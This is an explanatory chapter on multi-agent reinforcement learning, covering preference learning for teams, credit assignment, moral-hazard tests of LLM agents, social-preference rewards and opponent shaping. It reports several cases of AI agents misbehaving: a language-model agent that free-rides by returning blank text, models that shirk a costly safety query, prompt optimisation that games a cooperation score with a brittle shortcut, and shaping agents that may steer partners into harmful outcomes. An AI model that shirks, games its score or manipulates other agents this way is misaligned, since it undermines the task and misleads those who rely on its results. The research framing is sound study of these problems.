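A company that controls every agent in a team can end the social dilemma by rewarding each agent for the team's result, but it must be able to express that result as a number, and often it can't. For example, a warehouse operator can count the parcels its robots move per hour, but would struggle to write a formula that also covers blocked aisles and awkward parcels left for the next shift. A manager could probably still watch recordings of two shifts and say which went better. Multi-agent preference learning turns such comparisons into an objective for the whole team.

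### From comparisons to a trained team

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Record the team at work many times. Each recording, or joint trajectory, contains what every agent observed and did.
2. Show a judge two joint trajectories from the same task and ask which is better.
3. Fit a reward model that scores every step, so that the totals predict the judge's choices.
4. Train all the agents with reinforcement learning to raise the total.

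A trajectory's total score is its return, $R$. Step 3 usually takes the formula given earlier for pairs of examples, known as the Bradley-Terry model, and applies it to the returns of whole trajectories:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

If trajectory A has a return of 7 and B has 5, the judge should choose A with a probability of about 0.88. Fitting minimises the negative log of the probability assigned to the judge's actual choice. This penalty is 0.13 if the judge picks A and 2.13 if the judge picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one.

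A single judgement about a whole trajectory doesn't show which steps were good. A model that assigns all the reward to the last step fits that judgement as well as one that spreads the same total across the trajectory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that learned rewards tended to come in spikes, which are hard for reinforcement learning to use. They added a penalty for sudden changes in reward between neighbouring steps.

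In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to teams of language models that wrote, coded, used tools and planned trips together. In one version, they fitted a reward model, had the team attempt each task several times, and reinforced every agent's actions in the attempts that scored above average. In the other, they skipped the reward model and extended direct preference optimisation to the team. Preference training could nearly match training on a well-defined reward. The reward-model version did better on most tasks, but its results varied widely when comparisons were scarce.

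An untrained team produces few examples of good cooperation, so Liu and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training. They paired the team's latest attempts with attempts by another team, such as an earlier version of itself. Comparing against a team whose members shared all their information worked poorly in most domains when each agent being trained could see only its own part of the task. Such a team coordinates better, but the agents being trained could not reproduce behaviour that depended on seeing everything.

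The annotator in this set-up knows a hidden true reward, and training keeps the pairs whose winners have the highest returns. A manager who only says "the first shift was better" provides no returns, so a real project would need another way to select pairs. The results show that comparisons can recover a good reward that already exists, but they are weaker evidence about human judges, who may be inconsistent or miss things.

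### Working out which agent earned the judgement

As an example of the credit assignment problem, suppose that agents 1 and 2 contribute 4 and 3 points to trajectory A, and 1 and 4 points to trajectory B. The judge prefers A because its total is higher, 7 to 5, and training makes both agents' behaviour in A more likely, although agent 2 did better in B. Such errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but larger teams need more comparisons because each agent's contribution is a smaller part of what the judge sees.

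Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, address the problem by splitting the team's value into individual values. Their method works offline, which means that it learns from a fixed set of recordings and never lets the agents practise. It starts from two quantities. $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the team can expect from now on if it takes joint action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of the situation before anyone acts. The reward for a single step is then

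$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula lets the developer fit $Q$ to the judge's choices directly, without a separate reward model.

The method then writes the team's value as a weighted sum,

$$Q(s,a) = w_1 q_1(o_1,a_1) + \dots + w_n q_n(o_n,a_n) + b,$$

in which each $q_i$ depends only on what agent $i$ sees and does. No weight is negative, so with the weights fixed, an action that raises an agent's own value can't lower the team's.

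Finally, each agent learns to imitate its own recorded actions, with each example weighted by $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a joint action worth 1 point more than the situation's value gets a weight of 2.7, and one worth 1 point less gets 0.37. The weight depends on the whole team's actions, but because $Q$ is a sum of per-agent terms, the weight is a product with one factor per agent. If the agents chose independently in the recordings, the teammates' factors have the same average whatever agent 1 did, so on average only agent 1's own factor changes the relative weights of its actions.

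Bui and colleagues tested this on 19 battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit, with 2,000 labelled pairs per battle. These are the win rates averaged over the battles:

| Method | Rule-based labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the preferred trajectories | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Fit each agent separately, as if it were alone | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Fit a reward model, then train the team on it | 24.4% | 29.5% |
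| Split the team value with equal weights | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL: split the team value with learned weights | 35.1% | 38.5% |

Most of O-MAPL's gain comes from treating the team's value as a sum over the agents, which raises the win rate by about 10 points over fitting each agent separately. Learning the weights in that sum adds about 3 more points. This smaller gain is fairly consistent, since with rule-based labels O-MAPL beat the equal-weight version in 16 of the 19 battles. On three simulated robots with different agents controlling different joints, O-MAPL beat the best alternative by 25% on one and about 2% on the other two.

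No person labelled any of this data. The rule marked whichever trajectory came from the better set of recordings as preferred, and GPT-4o chose based on details such as the units' health and positions. Bui and colleagues say the method still needs many comparisons, which would be expensive to collect from people.

A sum with fixed weights can't represent every team task. For example, the two cars score 2 if both pull left or both pull right, and 0 otherwise. The individual values for "both left" and "both right" would have to add up to 4, but the two mismatches use the same four values and would have to add up to 0. O-MAPL avoids this contradiction by letting the weights vary with the situation and the joint action. But if half the recordings show both cars going left and half show both going right, each car learns to go left half the time, so they still choose different sides in half of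 their encounters.

### A separate judge for each agent

Another way to address the credit problem is to ask about one agent at a time. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, argue that people struggle to judge a whole team at once, especially when its members have different jobs. Their method, MAGPIE, gives each agent its own teacher, who compares trajectories by how well that agent did its job and helped the team. MAGPIE then fits a reward model for each agent and trains the team on the sum of their rewards.

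They prove that this leads to a Nash equilibrium of the team's true objective under some strong assumptions. One is that a teacher prefers a change in an agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the team's expected return. Another is that any harm to the other agents is smaller than the agent's own gain. The prisoner's dilemma breaks the second assumption if each teacher looks only at its own agent's payoff, because defecting gains an agent 1 point and costs its partner 2. The guarantee therefore covers teams whose teachers already take account of everyone, which requires much of the whole-team judgement the method was meant to avoid.

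Even with ideal teachers, improving one agent at a time can stop before the team reaches its best result. In the stag hunt, two agents that both hunt hares earn 2 points in total. If one switches to the stag alone, the total falls to 1, so its teacher rejects the change and the pair never earns the 4 points from hunting the stag together. Training on the summed reward models can avoid this because changes to both agents can be evaluated together, though a learning algorithm may still get stuck.

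MAGPIE performed nearly as well as an otherwise similar method trained on the true reward. The test tasks were three small navigation and communication games and a simulated phone production line, where three agents chose how fast to run the circuit-board, assembly and testing stages. In the game where three agents spread out to cover three landmarks, MAGPIE learned slightly more slowly and performed slightly worse at the end of training.

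The teachers were hand-written rules. In the landmark game, for instance, the rule rewarded short distances to the targets and penalised collisions, much like the true reward. A designer who can write such rules has already done much of the work of writing a reward function. Whether separate human judges would answer as consistently is not yet known.

### Why recordings of good teamwork are not enough

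Recordings from only excellent teams may not be enough to train several self-interested agents, because an agent's partner may try something the recordings leave out. For a single agent, data that covers the best behaviour is enough in theory, provided the learner is cautious and avoids whatever it hasn't seen.

Suppose the recordings show two agents only when both cooperate or both defect. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in what a lone defector gets, so judges would give the same answers in both games. Without seeing a lone defector, the learner can't tell whether mutual cooperation would last.

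Here a learner could play safe by always choosing mutual defection, which is an equilibrium of both games. Zhang and colleagues proved that there is no safe choice in general, using two one-round games in which one player picks a row to make the number high and the other picks a column to make it low:

| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
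| Bottom | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is top-left in game 1 and bottom-right in game 2. If the data contains only those two outcomes, every comparison is between 0.5 and 0.5, so the judge's answers are random in both games. A learner that settles on top-left has found the equilibrium in game 1, but in game 2 each player could gain 0.5 by switching. For any strategies the learner chooses, including mixed ones, the players' possible gains from switching add up to 1 across the two games, so their total is at least 0.5 in one of them.

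The second theorem is that it is enough for the data to cover an equilibrium and every way in which one agent alone can depart from it. In a one-round game with five agents and ten actions each, a given equilibrium and its single-agent departures make up only 46 of the 100,000 joint actions. But the designer doesn't know the equilibrium in advance, and the algorithm in the proof is too slow for practical use.

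Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a simpler algorithm on different mixtures of recordings, with preferences simulated from the true scores. The largest effect was in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen:

| Expert pairs | One expert, one weaker partner | Two weaker agents | Random play | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 35 |
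| 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 222 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 239 |

Data from experts alone probably failed because the judge was comparing recordings of similar quality, which gives the reward model little information. Random play adds contrast, but the score rose sharply only when some recordings showed an expert with a weaker partner. A second learning algorithm showed the same pattern, while a third scored only 17 even with the most varied data.

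The effect was smaller in other tasks. In a game where two agents tell each other where to go, adding random play to the expert data was enough, and adding recordings with one weaker agent didn't improve results further. In a chase that required precise movement, the share of expert data mattered more than variety. A sensible default is to include some recordings in which one agent at a time plays badly or selfishly, and to check whether they help.

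### Correct rewards can still lead to defection

Good data, an accurate reward model and a sound algorithm don't guarantee cooperation. If each judge in the prisoner's dilemma considers only one agent's payoff, the learned rewards reproduce the dilemma. If the recordings also include mutual defection and both outcomes in which only one agent departs from it, as the theorem requires, an algorithm with the theorem's guarantee will lead the agents to mutual defection or very close to it.

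The remedy is to ask the judges about the team's total, or to make selfish agents care somewhat about one another. Zhang and colleagues added the agents' learned rewards together before training, so the agents pursued a team objective. Their results support the advice about data, but they don't show what self-interested agents would do with correctly learned rewards.

### Shared rewards in teams of language models

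Developers first coordinated teams of language models mainly through written instructions. Anthropic's prompts for its Claude Research system, for example, specified the subagents' roles and how many to create. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would replace such scripts with training. The simplest training method is to score the team's final answer and give every agent that score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes several such methods and notes that one does not directly address free-riding.

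Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that one member of such a team can almost stop contributing. In their system, one agent planned how to solve a maths problem, another carried out the steps, and they shared a reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often returned blank text or copied the plan. The researchers measured each agent's influence by hiding its message from the model and checking how much the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the second had much less afterwards.

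Accuracy on 500 problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. That is a difference of three problems, so the loss of influence is better evidence of a fault than the drop in accuracy. An instruction not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%.

Both agents were the same network with different prompts and the same reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense by being lazy. The researchers attribute much of the laziness to the training formula, which divided each attempt's learning signal by its number of turns. If two attempts earned the same reward, each turn counted for 1/2 in a two-turn attempt and 1/4 in a four-turn one. Training therefore tended to favour short exchanges, and an agent that contributes nothing keeps exchanges short. Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. The full remedy, which reached 78.4%, also rewarded messages that influenced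 what came next and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again.

Influence is an imperfect measure of credit because misleading messages can also be influential. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2026) instead compares the team's results with and without one agent. This often improved two-agent reasoning, though the gains varied across models and datasets.

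Crediting each agent with the drop in score when it is removed can also assign more credit than the team earned. Suppose a solver alone gets 60% of problems right, a checker alone gets none, and together they get 80%. Removing the solver lowers the score by 80 points and removing the checker lowers it by 20, so the credits add up to 100 points when the team scored only 80. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the value each agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble. The solver adds 60 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so it gets 70. The checker gets 10, and the total is 80.

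Exact calculations like this need many reruns. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that reruns are more practical for language models than for robots. Returning a robot to an earlier decision means resetting its physical environment, whereas a developer can often restore a conversation and continue it with a different message. If the agents have changed something outside the conversation, such as a database, the developer has to restore that too.

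### Moral hazard: when helping has a private cost

An agent has an incentive to shirk when it bears the full burden of its effort but receives only part of the benefit. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem, called moral hazard in teams, in 1982. Suppose an action adds 1 point to the team's output but carries a 0.45-point penalty for the agent. If the agent receives half the output, its share of the added point is 0.5, so acting is in its interest. In a team of three with equal shares, its share is only 0.33, so acting is not in its interest, although the team would still be better off. Developers can create this situation by giving agents a shared reward and penalising each one for its own computing time.

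In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tests pairs of agents with a game. Each agent must choose from a list of options with visible values. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, it must give up 0.10 and an easy question of its own, worth 0.35. It can then post a warning on a shared board before both agents make their final choices. The team succeeds only if both agents choose the best safe option.

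To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that one query guaranteed success, and varied the share $\alpha$ of the team's 1-point reward that went to the model. A self-interested agent should query when $\alpha$ exceeds $0.35 + k$, where $k$ is the penalty for a query. The usual penalty is 0.10, which puts the threshold at 0.45. Three models switched close to the predicted threshold, with an average error of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never queried when doing so would have meant a net loss of 0.05, and always did when it would have meant a net gain of 0.05.

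Some models helped at their own expense. Fable 5 queried in 98% of the cases where doing so lost it points, and Opus in 46%, although both answered questions about the payoffs correctly. In their written explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized the other agent's safety. A model that understands the payoffs better can therefore help less if it uses that understanding to pursue its own reward.

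The full game, with no scripted partner, was much harder. Sol's teams succeeded every time, Opus's 78% of the time, and Fable's never. Fable queried in only 27% of cases. Of the 14 open-weight models, 11 succeeded less than 2% of the time, while agents choosing valid moves at random succeeded 12% of the time. Shirking explains only some of these failures. Some models queried but failed to pass on what they learned, and others often broke the required format, including Mistral NeMo, whose output was valid only 7% of the time.

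Malenfant then used GEPA, a tool that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt to raise a score, to improve the team's average reward. The success rate of the model Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to almost zero. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The new prompts included an instruction to avoid that option and take the next best, so the agents no longer needed each other's help.

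The shortcut failed when the pattern changed. With the same prompts, the optimised team's success rate fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option was unrelated to the visible values, and to zero when it was always the lowest-valued option. Muse's original prompt succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in those two versions. The optimised team scored better on the game it was trained for but was much worse at cooperating.

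Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, optimises prompts on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can solve them all. It replays each game with and without the query, and rewards the query only if it improves the result, after costs, in every version. With these prompts, Muse and Opus queried, relayed the warning and succeeded every time under all three patterns. The three smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99% of the time under the original pattern, but its teams succeeded in only 42% of games because warnings often did not arrive or were not used.

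CREDIT also made Opus query when it had no need to. When the unsafe option was always the lowest-valued one, an agent could just pick the option that looked best. Opus with its original prompt did this and succeeded every time with almost no queries. After CREDIT, it still succeeded every time but queried at every opportunity.

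## Making agents value one another's payoffs

One way to make agents value one another's payoffs is to add a fraction of the others' payoffs to each agent's own. Giving every member of a team the same reward is the extreme case of this method. The fraction can be fixed, or depend on who is ahead or how the partner has behaved. A fixed fraction is the simplest to build but also the easiest for a selfish partner to exploit.

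### The weight needed for cooperation

Suppose agent 1's reward is its own payoff plus $w$ times its partner's. The prisoner's dilemma used earlier then gives agent 1 these rewards:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2 + 2w | 3w |
| Agent 1 defects | 3 | 1 + w |

An agent that cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. If the agent's reward also counts its partner's payoff with weight $w$, cooperating changes that reward by $2w - 1$, whatever its partner does. The agent therefore loses nothing by cooperating at $w = 1/2$, and cooperation strictly dominates at larger weights. Independent learners with these larger weights will learn to cooperate unaided, because the slope of the reward in the agent's own probability of cooperating is $2w - 1$, which is positive, instead of the −1 it would be at $w = 0$.

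In general, the weight must be at least an agent's loss from cooperating divided by the others' total gain. In the three-player public goods game with $\alpha = 0.6$, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4 and raises the other two players' combined payoff by 1.2, so a weight of 1/3 is enough. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the loss is 0.6 and the gain is 0.8, so the weight must be at least 3/4. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can set $w = 1$, which makes every agent pursue collective welfare, but in a large group most of an agent's reward then depends on what other agents did.

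### Guilt and envy

Partly to avoid that problem, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalised unequal payoffs instead of summing them. They used a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain why people often share:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

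Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own payoff and $N$ is the number of agents. The first penalty applies when others are ahead of the agent, and the second when the agent is ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues call these simple models of envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 points and is 3 ahead, so its reward is $3 - 3\beta$. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 with no penalty, so it is an equilibrium if the guilt weight $\beta$ is at least 1/3. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the guilt weight. Each agent gets 1 with no penalty, and one that switched to cooperation would get 0 and fall 3 behind, for a reward of $-3\alpha$.

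Guilt thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where cooperating depends on trusting the partner. With $\beta = 1/2$ and no envy, cooperating is worthwhile if the partner is at least 2/3 likely to cooperate. Adding an envy weight of 1 raises the threshold to 8/9, because envy lowers the agent's utility from being exploited.

Envy can still help when agents can punish one another. Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two video-game-like worlds where agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and they never grow back in an area that has been picked clean. An agent could also give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

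Ordinary selfish learners failed in both Cleanup and Harvest. Adding guilt led two of the five agents to clean the water regularly in Cleanup, and the group's return rose substantially. Guilt helped much less in Harvest. A single envious agent could keep the other four from overharvesting by fining them, but the fines wasted a large part of what the group gained.

Better incentives explain only part of this effect. Because agents collect apples at different times, the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards count for less. An agent that took too many apples was penalised immediately, long before the apples ran out, and delaying the penalty removed its benefit. Guilt and envy seem to work largely by giving a learner an early signal of later harm.

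Because of the running totals, the weights also don't translate directly between games. The best guilt weight in these experiments was 0.05, far below 1/3, but each apple stayed in the total for many steps. If 95% of the total carried over at each step, for example, one apple could count up to 20 times.

### Populations with different social preferences

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources with others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists several orientations, including competitive (wanting to be as far ahead of others as possible) and altruistic (wanting others to have as much as possible).

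In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target for how payoffs were divided between itself and the others. They expressed the division as an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets the same as the others' average, and at 90° the others get everything. Each agent lost reward in proportion to the difference between the actual angle and its target.

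An agent with a target of 45° wants equal payoffs, not necessarily a high total. Suppose that missing the target by 45° costs 1.5 points in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a cooperator, the agent prefers to cooperate, which gives it 2 points, because defecting would give it 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. But it also prefers to defect against a defector, because mutual defection gives both agents the same payoff. An agent with a target of 90° does better by cooperating whether the other agent cooperates or defects.

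McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and a variant of Harvest, drawing five at random for each game. Agents in uniform populations all had the same target, while targets in mixed populations varied around an average. Equality ranges from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Population | Harvest: total return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
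|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniformly altruistic populations earned a lot in total but divided it unequally. Because each agent put more weight on the others' rewards than on its own, most did the unrewarded work while a few specialised in collecting apples. Mixed populations with an average of 75° avoided this, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much.

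McKee and colleagues attribute the gain to diverse preferences, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the gain may come from a target that is altruistic but not extreme. At 45°, where they trained both kinds of population, mixing made little difference in Cleanup and gave a modest gain in Harvest, well within the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in Harvest when the average was high, but had no clear benefit in Cleanup.

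### Fine-tuning a language model on moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied rewards of this kind to Gemma 2, a small language model from Google with 2 billion parameters. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defected. Its prompt gave the payoffs and each player's last move, and called the choices "action1" and "action2" so that the model would not simply recall the famous game. Reinforcement learning then used one of four rewards:

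| Reward | What the model received each round | What it learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | To defect |
| Utilitarian | Both players' payoffs added together | To cooperate |
| Norm | −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 | To keep the norm almost always, and to cooperate in general |
| Selfish plus norm | Its own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the norm | To cooperate about half the time while keeping the norm |

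Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns 1. The selfish reward still led to defection, probably because training credited each move only with its immediate payoff, which is always 1 point higher for defecting. The utilitarian reward makes foresight unnecessary because cooperating raises the two players' total by 2 points in the same round.

Moral rewards also partly reversed the effects of selfish training. When the researchers switched from the selfish reward to a moral one halfway through training, the model became more cooperative, and in later tests it played much like models trained only on moral rewards.

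Tennant and colleagues tested transfer by having the trained models play four other games against a random opponent, with new labels for the actions. Models trained on the norm followed it in all four. Models trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs or the opponent's last move, which is the wrong policy in the one game where mutual defection gives the highest total payoff. These models seem to have learned to cooperate by habit, which was the best policy in training, rather than to raise the total payoff.

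The models' behaviour also changed when the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, so some of what they had learned depended on the words themselves. *MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the test games resemble the training game too closely for the transfer results to show general moral learning.

### Training a selfish type and a moral type

A designer who can calculate the right choices in advance can fine-tune a model on them instead of using reinforcement learning. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked decisions for each of two types of agent. The selfish type maximises its own expected payoff. The moral type assigns a weight of $1 - \kappa$ to that goal and a weight of $\kappa$ to the payoff it would get if its partner followed the same strategy.

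The second term follows Kant's idea of acting only on rules that everyone could adopt. It ignores the partner's payoff, but it can have a similar effect to valuing that payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma table, cooperating earns 1 point less than defecting if the partner's choice is held fixed, but 1 point more if the partner makes the same choice. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection when $\kappa$ is 1/2 or more. Lu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1/2.

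All the training examples came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. The researchers then tested the models on that game, as well as on a two-player trust game and the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and both get very little if the other rejects it. The table compares the models with 112 people from an earlier experiment.

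| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish type | Moral type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperate after the first player cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperate after the first player defected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Return money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

GPT-4o already cooperated almost every time, so moral training didn't make it more cooperative, but it did change how the model responded to payoffs. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points, while one-sided defection gave the defector 90 and the cooperator 10. If both players cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, they average 50 points, so a moral agent should exploit a cooperator here. The trained model did so 68% of the time, compared with 10% for the original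 model.

The selfish type learned to defect as the second player but not to reason well as the first. In the same version of the game, it estimated that half of second players would return its cooperation and that 47% would cooperate even if it defected. Given those estimates, defecting is worth about 50 points and cooperating 27.5, yet it always cooperated. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training set had too many examples in which cooperating was the right first move.

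The two objectives transferred poorly to the ultimatum game. Both types should accept a low offer, because accepting pays more than rejecting. But when the offer was 15 points and rejection paid 10, the selfish type never accepted and the moral type accepted 2% of the time.

The results of a pricing game are also hard to explain from the trained objective. Two sellers set prices for 300 rounds. The competitive equilibrium price was 1.47 and the joint monopoly price was 1.93. A seller that imagines its rival charging the same price should lean towards the monopoly price. But under a prompt about protecting long-run profit, pairs of moral agents charged less than pairs of selfish agents or of untrained GPT-4o, though still more than 1.47. Under a prompt that encouraged undercutting, the moral agents often charged slightly less than 1.47. Lower prices are good for customers, but there were only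 three runs for each prompt, and the training may have taught the model an association with fairness that would not hold in other markets.

### Prompting for prosocial behaviour

Prompting takes much less compute than training, and a prompt can name a disposition directly. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 personas such as "a selfless philanthropist" or "a ruthless equities trader" and had it play six-round prisoner's dilemmas. They varied the wording, labels and other incidental features to create 450 simulated participants.

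Agents with altruistic personas cooperated 67% of the time, compared with 62% for cooperative personas, 56% for neutral ones, 41% for selfish ones and 34% for competitive ones. This order makes sense, but the cooperative persona raised cooperation only 6 percentage points above the neutral rate. Every agent was also told to earn as much money as possible, which may have weakened the personas' effect.

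The more useful difference between the personas was in how they treated partners that defected. In the newest of the three versions of GPT-3.5, altruistic personas cooperated at least 75% of the time even with a partner that always defected. Cooperative personas cooperated more with a tit-for-tat partner that opened by cooperating than with one that opened by defecting. However, they cooperated at least as much with a constant defector as with the tit-for-tat partner that opened by defecting, so they offered only weak protection against exploitation.

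Lu and colleagues compared prompting GPT-4o with training it. When the system prompt described either the selfish or the moral type, the model cooperated at high rates and responded little to payoffs. Training had a clearly stronger effect, cutting the selfish type's cooperation as second player to zero. However, the prompts were short, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that detailed instructions might have enforced the desired choices. The result also does not carry over to every model, since the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly cooperated in these games even without a selfish prompt.

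### Exploitation, and two ways to limit it

The main objection to all these methods is that an agent that cares about others unconditionally will also help agents that don't care about it. An agent with $w$ above 1/2 keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, selfishly trained language models exploited partners trained on summed rewards. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that earlier studies of moral alignment found that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but leave models more open to exploitation.

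If users keep switching to the agents that earn more, competition between developers could eliminate agents that value others' payoffs. This kind of selection drove payoffs down to the mutual-defection level in Tewolde and colleagues' simulated population. When pairs form at random, defectors earn 1 point more than cooperators on average, whatever the proportion of each.

One response is to make an agent's concern for its partner depend on the partner's behaviour, as Tennant and colleagues' combined reward does. If the opponent has just cooperated, defecting gains 1 point but incurs a 3-point penalty. If the opponent has just defected, defecting gains 1 point with no penalty. The best immediate response is therefore to copy the opponent's last move, which is tit-for-tat. The penalty is also easier to apply than a utilitarian reward, because the designer needs to observe only the opponent's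 last move, not its payoffs. However, the trained model didn't learn the full strategy, and the transfer tests used random opponents rather than ones trained to exploit it.

Guilt applies only to an agent that is ahead, so in the prisoner's dilemma table, an agent that expects its partner to defect will defect too, however large its guilt weight. In practice, this gave weak protection against exploitation. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because cooperation in Cleanup depended on the whole group being guilty.

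Conditional concern also has a drawback when agents make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on and average 1.5 points each instead of 2. More forgiving rules restore cooperation faster but let a deliberate exploiter gain more.

The other reply is to use unconditional concern only among agents that all have it, although some mixing with selfish agents is tolerable. Suppose each agent plays a fraction $a$ of its games with its own type and the rest with partners drawn at random. Cooperators then earn $2a - 1$ more than defectors, so they do better when $a$ is above one half. A warehouse operator can set $a$ to 1, but in an open market, concerned agents would need a way to recognise one another that selfish agents could not fake.

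## Training agents to account for how their partners learn

A selfish agent can have a reason to cooperate if its partner is still learning, because what the agent does now affects what its partner learns to do later. Independent learners ignore this effect. Opponent shaping methods train agents to account for it. ("Opponent" here means any other agent, even one with shared interests.) The agent still pursues its own payoff, so it has no reason to keep helping a partner that never responds. It may also learn to increase its payoff by steering its partner into an outcome that is bad for the partner.

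### LOLA: looking one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues introduced opponent shaping with a method they called LOLA, for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An independent learner changes its parameters $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, its expected return given its partner's current parameters. A LOLA agent instead raises

$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2},$$

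which is the return it will get after its partner has taken one learning step of size $\eta$. The partner's step depends on how agent 1 plays, so agent 1 can influence it. With one parameter per agent, the direction of agent 1's update is approximately

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}.$$

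An independent learner uses only the part before the plus sign. The part after it multiplies two quantities: how much agent 1 gains when its partner's parameter rises, and how much agent 1's own parameter changes the direction of its partner's learning.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this extra term is zero. Agent 2's payoff is $V_2 = 1 - q + 2p$, so its slope in $q$ is −1 whatever agent 1 does, and agent 1 can't change what agent 2 learns. Shaping needs repeated play, in which agent 1 can react to agent 2's earlier moves.

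Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $c$ after its partner defects and $c + r$ after its partner cooperates, so $r$ measures how strongly it reciprocates. If the partner cooperates with probability $q$ in every round, the average payoffs over a long game are

$$V_1 = 1 - c + (2 - r)q, \qquad V_2 = 1 + 2c + (2r - 1)q.$$

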